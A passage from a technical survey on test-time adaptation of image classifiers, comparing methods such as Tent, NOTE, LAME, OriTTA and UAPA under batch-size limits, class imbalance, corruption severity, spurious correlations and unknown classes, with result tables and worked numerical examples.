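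smoothed share = (average prediction + γ)/(1 + γK)

Here K is the number of classes, and γ is larger when the batch looks balanced. Suppose the roadside classifier's average prediction over a batch is 10% car, 80% lorry and 10% bus. With γ = 0.1, the smoothed shares are 15%, 69% and 15%. For one blurred picture, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.5 for car, 0.3 for lorry and 0.2 for bus. Multiplying these by the shares and rescaling raises the probability of lorry from 0.3 to 0.66. This helps if a convoy of lorries is passing, but if fog has made other vehicles look like lorries, the correction strengthens the mistake.

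Class frequencies in the training data also matter. Zhao and colleagues froze a well-trained feature extractor, trained only the final layer on data with skewed classes, and tested the model on CIFAR-10-C. When the test data had the same skew, Tent lowered the error from 12.6% to 7.0%. When the test classes were equally common, Tent raised it from 76.1% to 80.1%. Tent doesn't change the final layer, so it can't directly remove that layer's bias toward classes that were common in training.

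### Batch, group and layer normalisation

If batch statistics cause much of the harm, networks that don't use them should be more stable. Niu and colleagues tested this with group normalisation and with layer normalisation, which also computes its statistics within each image, but over all the features together instead of in groups. The table shows Tent's average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity:

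| Network | Source model | Batches of one image | 15 corruptions mixed together | Images sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6% | 21.5% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9% | 47.7% | 16.5% | 47.3% |

With batch normalisation, Tent's accuracy was close to random guessing in all three conditions. In separate tests under Gaussian noise, its accuracy dropped sharply when batches had fewer than eight images, and it also fell as the classes at each point in the stream became more imbalanced. With layer normalisation, Tent was much more accurate than the source model on single images and sorted streams.

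The transformer lost accuracy on some corruptions, which its averages do not show. On the sorted streams, Tent lowered the transformer's accuracy from 6.7% to 1.4% under shot noise. It also lowered accuracy on snow and frost, as it had in the earlier tests on vision transformers.

Mixed corruptions are a problem for batch normalisation because it computes one mean over images from several different distributions. The other two networks don't use batch statistics, but they also lost accuracy on the mixture. Niu and colleagues attribute these losses to collapse during a long run of entropy minimisation. The effect also depended on the severity of the corruption. At medium severity, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy on the mixture from 53.8% to 70.2% but lowered the group-normalised network's from 54.0% to 33.1%.

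The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of normalisation, because a transformer differs from a ResNet in many other ways and the two ResNets had different source accuracies. The adaptation task also matters. Rotation prediction worked on the batch-normalised network even with one image at a time, mainly because the method makes 20 altered copies of the image, which serve as a batch.

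### NOTE, RoTTA and LAME

NOTE modifies batch normalisation and changes which images the model learns from. For each image, it computes the mean of a feature over the L positions in the picture and compares it with the stored mean. Chance alone would produce differences of around σ/√L, where σ is the stored standard deviation. NOTE ignores any difference up to four times this size and corrects the stored mean only by the excess. It treats the variance similarly.

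Suppose the stored mean is 0, σ is 1 and L is 64, so the tolerance is 0.5. NOTE makes no correction for an image with a mean of 0.3. For an image with a mean of 1.2, it subtracts 0.7, leaving 0.5. In the earlier example with classes A and B, the second image would therefore stay on class A's side, whatever else was in the batch.

For its updates, NOTE keeps a memory of 64 images:

1. Predict the class of each new image. While the memory has room, store the image.
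2. Once the memory is full, check whether the predicted class is the most common one there. If it isn't, replace a random image from the most common class with the new one.
3. If it is, let the new image replace a random one from its own class, with a probability equal to the number of images of that class in memory divided by the number seen so far.
4. After every 64 images, slightly update the stored statistics from the memory and take one entropy step on the scales and shifts.

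The third rule makes early and late images of a class equally likely to be in the memory. The memory as a whole resembles a shuffled, balanced stream.

Gong and colleagues compared error rates on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with α = 0.1 for the ordered streams. They also tested three naturally ordered streams: driving images with added rain, activities recorded by body-worn sensors, and behaviour recorded by smartphones.

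| | CIFAR-10-C, ordered | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | Driving | Body sensors | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 42.3% | 12.3% | 62.6% | 50.2% |
| Tent | 76.4% | 18.8% | 39.6% | 64.1% | 56.0% |
| LAME | 36.2% | 44.1% | 11.3% | 61.0% | 50.7% |
| NOTE | 21.1% | 20.1% | 10.9% | 51.0% | 45.4% |

Tent did best of the four methods on shuffled CIFAR-10-C but was less accurate than the source model on every ordered stream, including the three natural ones. NOTE improved on the source model every time.

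Adaptation accounts for only part of this improvement, however, because NOTE also requires training the network with the new normalisation layers from the start. On CIFAR-10-C, those layers alone, without updates, reduced the error to 24.6% in either order. The memory and updates lowered it further, to 21.1%, on the ordered stream. Balancing the memory by predicted class added little, since a memory that sampled evenly over time, regardless of class, reached 20.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, class balancing helped slightly, lowering the error from 48.2% to 47.0%.

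RoTTA, which Yuan, Xie and Li introduced in 2023, also learns from a class-balanced memory. Like CoTTA, it gets its pseudo-labels from a slowly changing copy of the model, called a teacher, which limits the effect of any one update. The same work popularised a harder test, called practical test-time adaptation in *GoTTA be Diverse*, where the type of shift changes over time and the classes are unbalanced within each batch. Both NOTE and RoTTA depend on the model's predictions being good enough to sort the memory by class. If the model labels most lorries as buses, a memory that looks balanced will contain too few real buses and too many lorries.

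LAME leaves the model's parameters alone and corrects only its outputs. It assumes that images with similar features have the same label. For image i and class k, it starts from the source model's probability q and repeats this update until the values settle:

new z(i, k) ∝ q(i, k) × exp(Σ w(i, j) × z(j, k)), summed over the other images j

Here z is the corrected probability and w measures how similar two images' features are. The blurred picture has probabilities of 0.5 for car, 0.3 for lorry and 0.2 for bus. If it has two close neighbours, each with w = 1 and probabilities of 0.9 for lorry and 0.05 for both car and bus, the first update raises its probability of lorry to 0.70.

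LAME carries nothing over between batches, so its mistakes can't build up. Boudiaf and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on ordered streams. On shuffled, balanced streams it didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy by about half a point. In a batch of one, an example has no neighbours, so LAME can't change its predicted class. LAME also depends on the source model's features. If fog makes lorries look similar to buses in those features, their neighbours will be misleading.

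In the same tests, Boudiaf and colleagues chose one group of settings for each method by its average over 12 validation scenarios. With those settings, none of the methods that update the model did clearly better than the source model on the test scenarios. Settings that suited Tent in one scenario lowered accuracy by up to 66 points in another.

Later methods have mostly refined the memory. *BP-TTA* (2026) keeps a class-balanced memory and uses it to rebuild each incoming batch, accounting for which classes have just arrived. It also compares new features with a running prototype of each class. *ADVMEM* (2025) changes the memory's initial contents. Its tests used video in which each object appears for 64 consecutive frames, and existing methods did worse when they processed those frames in smaller batches.

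### Adapting to one image at a time

A memory still has to fill up from the stream, which can take a long time if the classes arrive in blocks. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, avoid this by working out where each class's features should be before any test image arrives. Adaptation doesn't change the final layer, so that layer's weights still show which features it expects for each class. Their method, OriTTA, works as follows:

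1. For each class, start from a random image and adjust its pixels until the source model is as confident as possible that it belongs to the class. This needs no training data.
2. Choose a new origin in the feature space, where all the classes score about equally, close to the average features of these artificial images. From there, draw an axis for each class and mark an ideal point on it.
3. When a test image arrives, use it for an update only if its features lie in a cone around the axis of its predicted class and are among the closest fifth so far to the ideal point. The update pulls them towards the axis and penalises features that are too far from the origin.
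4. Keep one image per predicted class in memory, beginning with the artificial ones. Regularly pull the features of these stored images towards their ideal points, so that classes missing from the stream don't drift.
5. Reclassify the memory from time to time. If the model assigns more than a quarter of it to one class, restore the source model.

The last check works even when the stream contains only one class. A long run of "lorry" predictions could come from a convoy or from a collapsed model, but a model that hasn't collapsed should always give varied predictions on a memory with one image per class.

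Hwang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C at the highest severity with the group-normalised ResNet-50, processing one image at a time. They reset the models to their source parameters before each new corruption. Niu and colleagues had measured this network's accuracy without adaptation at 30.6%.

| | Shuffled | Classes in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 24.9% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% |
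| SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 49.0% |

The order of the stream made little difference to most of these methods once they no longer depended on batch statistics. EATA was the exception, losing over seven points on the blocked stream.

Averages over a few runs can hide the fact that a method sometimes fails completely. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test 100 times in different random orders. DeYO's accuracy fell below 5% in 66 runs, and Tent's did in all 100. SAR, EATA and OriTTA never collapsed. OriTTA was the most accurate of the three at 59.0%, compared with 46.2% for EATA.

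When the models went through all 15 corruptions without a scheduled reset, OriTTA still averaged 40.8% accuracy on the shuffled stream. EATA, the next best method, averaged 27.3%, which was below the source model.

On a vision transformer with shuffled images, OriTTA led the next-best method by only 0.6 points, and on noise corruptions with the ResNet-50 it was two to three points behind the best method. Like NCTTA, it relies on the model's own predictions, so it can pull a misclassified image further in the wrong direction.

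### Balanced predictions for unbalanced classes

DSBR, SHOT's evenness penalty and several other remedies for collapse favour balanced predictions. If the true classes are unbalanced, perfectly balanced predictions must include errors. For example, when 95% of tissue samples are normal, a model that predicts "tumour" half the time misclassifies at least 45% of all samples. Most methods only encourage balance, so the harm depends on how strongly they do so.

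In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) measured the loss of accuracy with a method called SCALAR. SCALAR keeps a queue of recent predictions, normally 1,024, and rescales them until each class's total is close to a chosen target. It then uses the rescaled predictions for the current batch as pseudo-labels, alongside the original training objective.

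For example, suppose the model gives four pictures probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for "lorry", with the rest going to "bus". The totals are 3 and 1, while an even target would be 2 and 2. SCALAR multiplies the "lorry" column by 2/3 and the "bus" column by 2, then rescales each picture's probabilities to add up to one. After one round, the probabilities for "lorry" are 0.75, 0.57, 0.44 and 0.33, so the pseudo-label for the last two pictures changes to "bus". This corrects two errors if those pictures show buses, but creates two if they show lorries.

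The main test used a vision transformer on skewed ImageNet-C streams. Within each corruption, 50 classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, so 5% of the classes supplied 84% of the images. The table shows error rates for a teacher-based method at three adaptation speeds, with and without SCALAR:

| Adaptation speed | No balancing | Even target | True class frequencies as target |
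|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Low | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

At high speed, the method without balancing collapsed in two of three runs, and balancing toward even a badly mismatched target prevented this. At low speed, where adaptation was already stable, the uniform target added 1.6 points of error, and using the true class frequencies as the target was also slightly worse than no balancing. The mismatch therefore can't fully explain the added error.

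If the model had spread its predictions exactly evenly over the 1,000 classes, it would have been wrong at least 79% of the time on this stream. Its error with SCALAR was much lower, so its predictions stayed far from even.

The loss of accuracy was greater when most classes never appeared. Amar and Lindenbaum ran EATA five times through a stream containing only 50 of the 1,000 classes. At a low learning rate, its error fell from 51.2% in the first pass to 44.2% in the fifth, as the model specialised in the classes present. The error fell only to 48.7% with an even target, but to 42.6% with the true frequencies. At a higher learning rate, EATA collapsed in one of two runs, and its error in the fifth pass averaged 76.9%, compared with 52.9% for the even target and 37.3% for the true frequencies.

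An even target therefore reduces the risk of collapse but lowers accuracy somewhat when adaptation would have been stable without it. These comparisons are against the same methods without balancing, not against the source model, so they don't show whether adapting with an even target is worse than not adapting at all. The true class frequencies were usually the better target, but finding them normally requires labels.

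## Which distribution shifts adaptation makes worse

Adaptation often improves accuracy most on severe corruptions, and it can lower accuracy when the data have hardly changed. These results only partly support the idea that adaptation fails under severe shifts because a model that makes many mistakes has more of them to reinforce. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes similar reasoning behind many methods, in which low-entropy inputs probably reflect mild drift and high-entropy inputs can give noisy gradients and unstable updates.

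### Mild and severe corruptions

Guha Majumdar and Saha compared three methods with one source model on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. The model was a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with batch normalisation, trained on clean images. The methods were re-estimated batch statistics, Tent, and the researchers' own version of EATA. Each method started from the source model in every condition and processed 10,000 images in batches of 200. These are the average accuracies over the 15 corruption types:

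| Severity | Source model | New batch statistics | Tent | Tent's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 12.6 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 17.2 |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 24.9 |

Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.29 points over all 75 conditions (95% confidence interval 10.28 to 16.29). Using new batch statistics alone gained 12.17 points, so most of the benefit required no gradient step. Tent's gain ranged from 5.1 points on weather effects to 28.0 on noise. The source model did worst on impulse noise at the highest severity, where Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%.

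Tent did worse than the source model in six conditions, all of them mild. At the mildest brightness change, it was 1.14 points less accurate. About 70% of that drop came from using new batch statistics, and the rest came from the entropy step. The stored training statistics were probably still nearly right for these pictures, so replacing them with estimates from 200 images added noise and corrected little.

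These losses are small compared with the gains. Suppose a camera took only two kinds of picture, one on which Tent loses 1.14 points and a severely corrupted kind on which it gains 24.93. Tent would break even if the severely corrupted pictures made up 4.4% of the total, and would reduce overall accuracy if they made up less.

The version of EATA gained 12.25 points, almost the same as new batch statistics, and the paper suggests that EATA's filtering left little to learn from. A likely cause is the threshold of one filter, which discards an image if its predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier ones. If that average is uniform across ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, so the filter would reject nearly every image. With 1,000 classes, the similarity would be 0.03 and the image would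 pass. The result is therefore weak evidence of how EATA performs with a threshold suited to ten classes.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the batch size for six corruptions at severities 3 and 5:

| Batch size | New batch statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3% | 83.8% |
| 128 | 83.4% | 85.1% |
| 512 | 83.6% | 84.8% |

The source model averaged 68.5% on the same data. With new batch statistics, accuracy rose with every increase in batch size in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity, as one would expect from less noisy estimates. Tent's accuracy did so in only five, and in the other seven it peaked at a batch size of 128 and then fell slightly. Larger batches also mean fewer updates. For 10,000 images, Tent takes 313 steps with batches of 32 but only 20 with batches of 512. The experiment didn't vary the number of steps independently of batch size, so it can't show whether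 fewer updates caused the decline.

In a final test, the methods ran through 256 batches at the highest severity without a reset. The stream cycled through the six corruptions in blocks of 32 batches, so Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% on the first block of noise to 76.4% on the second, and from 86.5% to 86.7% on blur. There was no sign of collapse, although longer streams can cause it.

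All of these results come from one batch-normalised network and one ten-class image dataset. The 75 conditions use altered copies of the same 10,000 images, so they are not 75 independent tests of adaptation.

### Severity, source accuracy and normalisation

In other networks, adapting to severe corruption can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested group and layer normalisation on CIFAR-10-C, and *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues, 2026) tested both on ImageNet-C. The table combines their results for Tent with those of Guha Majumdar and Saha. All rows are at the highest severity, and the last column counts the corruption types on which Tent did worse than the source model.

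| Test set | Network | Normalisation | Source model | Tent | Types harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet-28-10 | Batch | 56.5% | 81.4% | 0 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-26 | Group | 69.1% | 63.2% | 5 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Small vision transformer | Layer | 85.8% | 91.9% | 0 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | Group | 31.4% | 20.9% | 12 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C | Vision transformer | Layer | 39.8% | 53.0% | 1 of 15 |

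At a fixed severity, the number of shift types on which adaptation lowers accuracy ranges from 0 to 12, so severity can't fully explain the harm. The source model's accuracy can't fully explain it either. On impulse noise, the batch-normalised WideResNet started at 27.1% accuracy and gained 40 points, while the group-normalised ResNet-26 started at 48.5% and lost 31. These two networks also differ in size and training, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

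Within a single network, the source model's accuracy on a corruption sometimes predicts whether adaptation will help. Tent made the ResNet-26 less accurate on the five corruptions where the source model was less than 60% accurate (the three types of noise, glass blur and pixelation). It improved accuracy on all nine where the source model was at least 74% accurate and made no difference on JPEG compression, where the source model's accuracy was in between.

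The pattern of adaptation doing more harm where the model starts out less accurate does not hold on ImageNet-C. Adaptation lowered the group-normalised ResNet-50's accuracy on frost from 47.0% to 13.4%, but raised it on pixelation from 29.2% to 49.5%.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how varied their predictions are. At 30% accuracy, one model's mistakes may be spread over hundreds of classes while most of another's fall in a single class. During adaptation, many images push the second model's shared parameters towards the same wrong answer. This happened in severe fog, where one class received a quarter of the predictions before adaptation and Tent made the group-normalised network collapse onto that class.

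Severe corruption makes such a bias more likely, which helps explain why severity seems to cause the harm. But the bias can be reduced without changing the severity. At the highest severity, the penalty on bias in *Adapt in the Wild* turned Tent's average loss of accuracy on a group-normalised ResNet-50 into a large gain. In tests by Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, EATA improved this type of network on all 15 corruptions, including fog. It is unclear whether varied predictions also explain the difference between frost and pixelation, because checking this would require the predicted class frequencies for both.

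New batch statistics can remove some of this bias before the first gradient step, but they introduce a small error on mild corruptions. Harm on mild and severe corruptions can therefore have different causes. In the batch-normalised network, noisy statistics immediately caused most of the accuracy loss on slightly brightened pictures, whereas in the group-normalised ResNet-26 the loss built up over the updates. When the model was reset after every batch, Tent did slightly better than the source model on all 15 corruptions.

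Even with the same network and corruption, the outcome can depend on the random seed, as it did when Shamsi and colleagues ran DeYO five times.

### Weak source models and training augmentation

Zhao and colleagues also studied how the source model's quality affects adaptation. They saved a ResNet-26 at many points during training, then adapted each saved version to CIFAR-10-C. Versions that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards. SHOT lowered the accuracy of some of the weakest versions.

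This may be compatible with the finding that Tent improves accuracy most where the source model is least accurate. Guha Majumdar and Saha compared one fully trained model across corruptions, while Zhao and colleagues compared models at different stages of training on the same corruptions. A well-trained model may do badly on noisy pictures mainly because its normalisation is off, which adaptation can correct, whereas a model that has barely begun training may lack useful features altogether. Zhao and colleagues also plotted accuracy after adaptation, not the gain from it, and a model that starts out more accurate would tend to end up more accurate even if every model gained the same amount.

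Their results on data augmentation need similar care. Augmentation means altering the training pictures so that the model learns to cope with variation. The study compared five policies:

- no augmentation
- standard augmentation, with random crops and horizontal flips
- MixUp, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels
- AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one picture
- PixMix, which mixes pictures with complex patterns such as fractals

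Training with AugMix or PixMix made the source model much more accurate on corrupted images, but adaptation then improved accuracy only a little. Models trained with standard augmentation, or none, gained more from adaptation. The paper concludes that training methods that improve robustness can be bad for test-time adaptation. The same pattern appeared in a WideResNet and a compact transformer.

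Among fully trained models, those trained with AugMix and PixMix gained less from adaptation but still had the highest accuracy afterward. They probably gained less because they had already learned to handle some of the variation that adaptation would otherwise have corrected. Someone choosing a model for the roadside camera would do better with strong augmentation, but should expect less from adaptation and might decide it isn't worth the risk.

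### New photographs and changes of style

Artificial corruptions are convenient because researchers can control their severity, but many real shifts have no such scale. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of about 2,000 new photographs, collected to resemble the original CIFAR-10 test images as closely as possible. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues found that several methods did worse than the source model on it. The table shows error rates, so lower is better:

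| | Reset after each batch | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| New batch statistics | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Tent | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| SAR | 17.1% | 18.0% |
| SHOT | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| MEMO | 10.8% | 14.2% |
| CoTTA | 19.1% | 39.4% |

Tent raised the error by 5.1 points online. Updating only the batch statistics raised it by 6.2, so Tent's entropy updates offset 1.1 points of the increase. SHOT and MEMO were more accurate than the source model when they were reset for each batch, but less accurate when they carried their updates forward.

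Sreeram and colleagues ran a comparable test in 2026 with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's validation images. The losses were much smaller, but no method improved either of the two networks. An unadapted ResNet-50 was 63.2% accurate, and the adapted versions ranged from 62.6% to 63.2%. An unadapted vision transformer was 75.5% accurate, and the adapted versions ranged from 72.4% to 75.5%.

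Adaptation with Tent helped more when the change of style was larger. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Zhao and colleagues trained on one style and tested on others, and Tent lowered the error from 39.5% to 22.7%. On Office-Home, where the styles are closer, Tent lowered it only from 39.2% to 37.6%. When Nguyen Phuong and colleagues repeated the comparison, Tent again raised accuracy, from 72.3% to 75.0% on PACS and from 59.1% to 61.1% on Office-Home. EATA, which was the safest method on their corrupted images, lowered accuracy on Office-Home to 52.3%.

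The choice of method mattered even more on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. In the tests by Sreeram and colleagues, the vision transformer was 59.5% accurate without adaptation and between 52.7% and 66.2% accurate with it, depending on the method.

Averages over several kinds of shift can make a method look safer than it is. In Zhao and colleagues' results, online CoTTA had an average error of 41.6% over CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1, Office-Home and PACS, compared with 34.0% for the source model, although they write that every method except online MEMO improved average performance.

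Evidence from outside photography is less favourable to adaptation. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested large models of brain-wave recordings under realistic shifts. Adaptation gave inconsistent gains and often did worse than leaving the model alone. Methods that update parameters by gradient descent were the most likely to do harm. T3A, which leaves the network's parameters unchanged, was more stable and often helped. It classifies each input by comparing its features with a typical example of each class, and it re-estimates those examples from the new data.

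### Misleading correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but not in general, such as the link between background and bird type in Waterbirds. Such a link can change without making the images noisier or harder to see, so corruption severity doesn't measure this kind of shift.

ColoredMNIST can show an extreme form of this shift. In the version Zhao and colleagues used, the digits are divided into two classes and coloured red or blue. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one part of the data and 10% of the time in another. A model that learned to rely on colour in the first part would be confidently wrong 90% of the time in the second, so making its predictions more certain would not help.

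Zhao and colleagues measured these error rates, using the worst-performing group for Waterbirds:

| | Waterbirds | ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 29.1% | 85.6% |
| New batch statistics | 38.1% | 83.9% |
| Tent, reset after each batch | 37.7% | 83.9% |
| Tent, online | 24.2% | 84.3% |
| NOTE, online | 43.3% | 83.4% |
| SHOT, online | 27.0% | 89.7% |
| T3A | 22.3% | 88.1% |
| Rotation prediction, online | 24.0% | 67.1% |

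On ColoredMNIST, some methods reduced the error, but none came close to the 50% error of random guessing. On Waterbirds, only T3A and rotation prediction improved consistently. Online Tent improved only when its settings were chosen using the true labels, which the paper calls impractical.

Retests without that advantage agree that Tent harms the worst group. The paper that introduced DeYO had reported a loss of 10.8 points in that group on Waterbirds, with almost no change in average accuracy. In the 2026 tests by Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, Tent lowered the worst group's accuracy from 62.9% to 55.0% but raised the average from 81.8% to 83.6%. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that adaptation had worked. On ColoredMNIST both fell, the average from 63.5% to 56.5% and the worst group from 20.1% to 9.0%. (That source model was much more accurate than the one in the 2023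 tests, so the two sets of ColoredMNIST results are not directly comparable.)

DualTTA combines DeYO's shuffling test for reliance on shape with a second test, which makes small random changes to the mean and spread of an image's early features. These changes alter the image's style but not its content, so a prediction based on content should change little. DualTTA lowers the entropy of predictions that pass both tests, raises the entropy of those that fail both, and does not adapt on the rest.

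Under impulse noise on ImageNet-C, 71% of the predictions that passed were correct, and 82% of those that failed were wrong. DualTTA raised the worst group's accuracy to 72.5% on Waterbirds and 68.8% on ColoredMNIST, which both test spurious correlations. But on image corruptions, with the group-normalised ResNet-50, it was less accurate than the source model for zoom blur, snow, frost and fog. In fog, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 20.7%.

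### Inputs from unknown classes

In the shifts described so far, every input belongs to a class in the model's training data. But a roadside classifier trained only on cars, lorries and buses will also receive images of tractors, deer and empty roads. It has to give each of them one of its three labels, and entropy minimisation then raises the probability it assigns to that label. The update changes shared parameters, so it can also affect the predictions for real cars and lorries.

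Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, using streams in which half of every batch came from unknown classes. They mixed CIFAR-10-C pictures with photographs of house numbers that had the same corruptions, all at the highest severity. They ran a batch-normalised WideResNet-40-2 through the corruptions in turn without resetting it. They measured accuracy on the known classes alone, and used AUC to measure how well the model separated known pictures from unknown ones.

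| | Accuracy on known classes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7% | 77.9% |
| New batch statistics | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Tent | 79.1% | 67.8% |
| EATA | 76.2% | 55.4% |
| COME | 85.3% | 75.3% |
| CoTTA | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| UAPA | 84.5% | 96.2% |

New batch statistics still gave a gain of 2.5 points, even though half the images used to compute them came from unknown classes. Tent's gradient updates turned that gain into a loss of 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10.1, by contrast, the new statistics caused the loss and the updates recovered part of it. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the unknown classes, because the updates also accumulated across corruptions.

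EATA did even worse than Tent here, but on CIFAR-100-C it raised accuracy from 53.3% to 61.3%, while Tent lowered it to 50.2%. Entropy filters help only if the model is uncertain about pictures from classes it has never seen, and it can be confident about them instead.

Tent can still improve on the source model when the test data includes unknown classes. On small, corrupted ImageNet images, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 22.4% to 25.5%, although new batch statistics alone reached 33.8%. In another test, Hu and colleagues took both the known and unknown classes from CIFAR, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. Tent raised accuracy from 66.8% to 73.7%, slightly more than new batch statistics did.

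The kind of unknown input matters too. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) mixed known classes with pure noise, handwritten digits or house numbers. These are the accuracies on the known classes:

| Unknown inputs | ImageNet-C, source model | ImageNet-C, Tent | ImageNet-R, source model | ImageNet-R, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 11.8% | 9.3% | 24.7% | 16.9% |
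| Digits | 11.3% | 15.3% | 23.6% | 19.8% |
| House numbers | 11.6% | 17.3% | 22.5% | 20.1% |

On ImageNet-C, Tent did harm only when the unknown inputs were noise. On ImageNet-R, it did harm with all three.

UAPA, Hu and colleagues' method, tries to separate pictures of unknown classes from the rest before updating the model. It uses an unadapted copy of the model to compare each picture's features with the final-layer weights of every known class, then combines the result with an uncertainty score from the adapted model's logits. The update lowers prediction entropy for pictures classified as known and raises it for the others. It also pulls the features of known pictures towards a running average for their predicted class and pushes those of unknown pictures away from all the averages.

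UAPA mainly helped the model recognise unknown pictures. On the known classes of CIFAR-10-C, it was only 0.3 points more accurate than using new batch statistics, and it was less accurate than both COME and CoTTA.

Raising entropy can also do harm when a method mistakes a known object for an unknown one. If UAPA makes this mistake with a foggy lorry, it trains the model to be less certain about lorries. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) warns that such mistakes can severely reduce accuracy on known classes. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) examined UniEnt, an earlier method that raises the entropy of suspected unknowns, on a mixture of CIFAR-100-C and corrupted pictures of textures. UniEnt used the source model's knowledge to separate the two, and it mistook more than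 half of the pictures from known classes for unknowns and raised their entropy.

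## Auxiliary self-supervised tasks that conflict with the main task

Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling train a model on its own predictions, whereas rotation prediction trains it on a target known to be correct, the angle by which the program rotated the image. The update can still reduce accuracy on the main task, because getting better at predicting rotations doesn't always make a model better at recognising objects.

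Sun and colleagues introduced a two-branched network in which a shared extractor, with parameters θ, feeds a main head that predicts the class and an auxiliary head that predicts the angle. Training minimises the sum of the two heads' losses.

At test time, the method lowers only the auxiliary loss and does not update the main head, so the main head classifies the image using features that have changed since it was trained.

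Rotation prediction doesn't reward collapse as entropy minimisation can, because labelling every picture "bus" doesn't help a model predict angles. On the most skewed CIFAR-10 stream that Zhao and colleagues tested, online rotation prediction had an error of 9.0%, compared with 76.3% for Tent and 7.8% for the source model. Auxiliary tasks also suit models that predict a quantity and so have no class probabilities to sharpen.

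The method requires more work before deployment than Tent, which can adapt a finished classifier. Someone has to choose the auxiliary task, add the second head and train both tasks together on the labelled data. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) builds on the same two-headed design for hospital patients.

### The gradient condition

Let g(main) and g(aux) be the gradients of the two losses with respect to θ. A step of size η changes θ to θ − η g(aux). If the step is small, the effect on the main loss is approximately:

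new main loss ≈ old main loss − η × (g(main) · g(aux))

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. A positive inner product means the step lowers the main loss, while a negative one means the gradients conflict and the step raises the loss.

For example, suppose the extractor has two parameters, a and b, both equal to 1. The main head predicts a + b, the auxiliary head predicts a, and each loss is half the squared error. The auxiliary target is 2, so the auxiliary gradient g(aux) is (−1, 0), and a gradient descent step of size 0.1 raises a to 1.1.

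| Main target | g(main) | Inner product | Main loss before | Main loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.500 | 0.605 |

The auxiliary loss falls from 0.500 to 0.405 in both cases. The cases differ only in the main target, which the method has no access to. Without that true label, nobody can calculate the inner product at test time.

Sun and colleagues proved a version of this condition for one step on one input. Their theorem assumes that:

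- the main loss is differentiable and convex in the parameters
- the main loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most β times as much as the parameters do
- neither gradient is ever longer than G
- the inner product is greater than some positive number ε

A step of size η = ε/(βG²) then lowers the main loss. Smoothness limits how much the curve of the loss can undo the gain:

new main loss ≤ old main loss − η × (g(main) · g(aux)) + (β/2) × η² × ‖g(aux)‖²

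With the assumed bounds, the main loss falls by at least ε²/(2βG²). This inequality doesn't require convexity, so it can apply to real networks, whose losses aren't convex. If the main loss is convex and the inner product is negative, a step of any size raises the main loss, because a convex function never lies below its tangent.

The theorem doesn't cover repeated steps. In the example with a main target of 3, suppose the auxiliary target is 4 instead of 2. The two gradients point in the same direction at first, and the main loss reaches zero when a reaches 2. But further steps on the auxiliary loss move a towards 4, where the main loss is 2.0, four times its starting value.

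In real networks, the condition predicted improvement well on average. Across the 75 corrupted test sets of CIFAR-10-C, Sun and colleagues found that the average inner product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in error from episodic adaptation, and 0.89 with the improvement from online adaptation.

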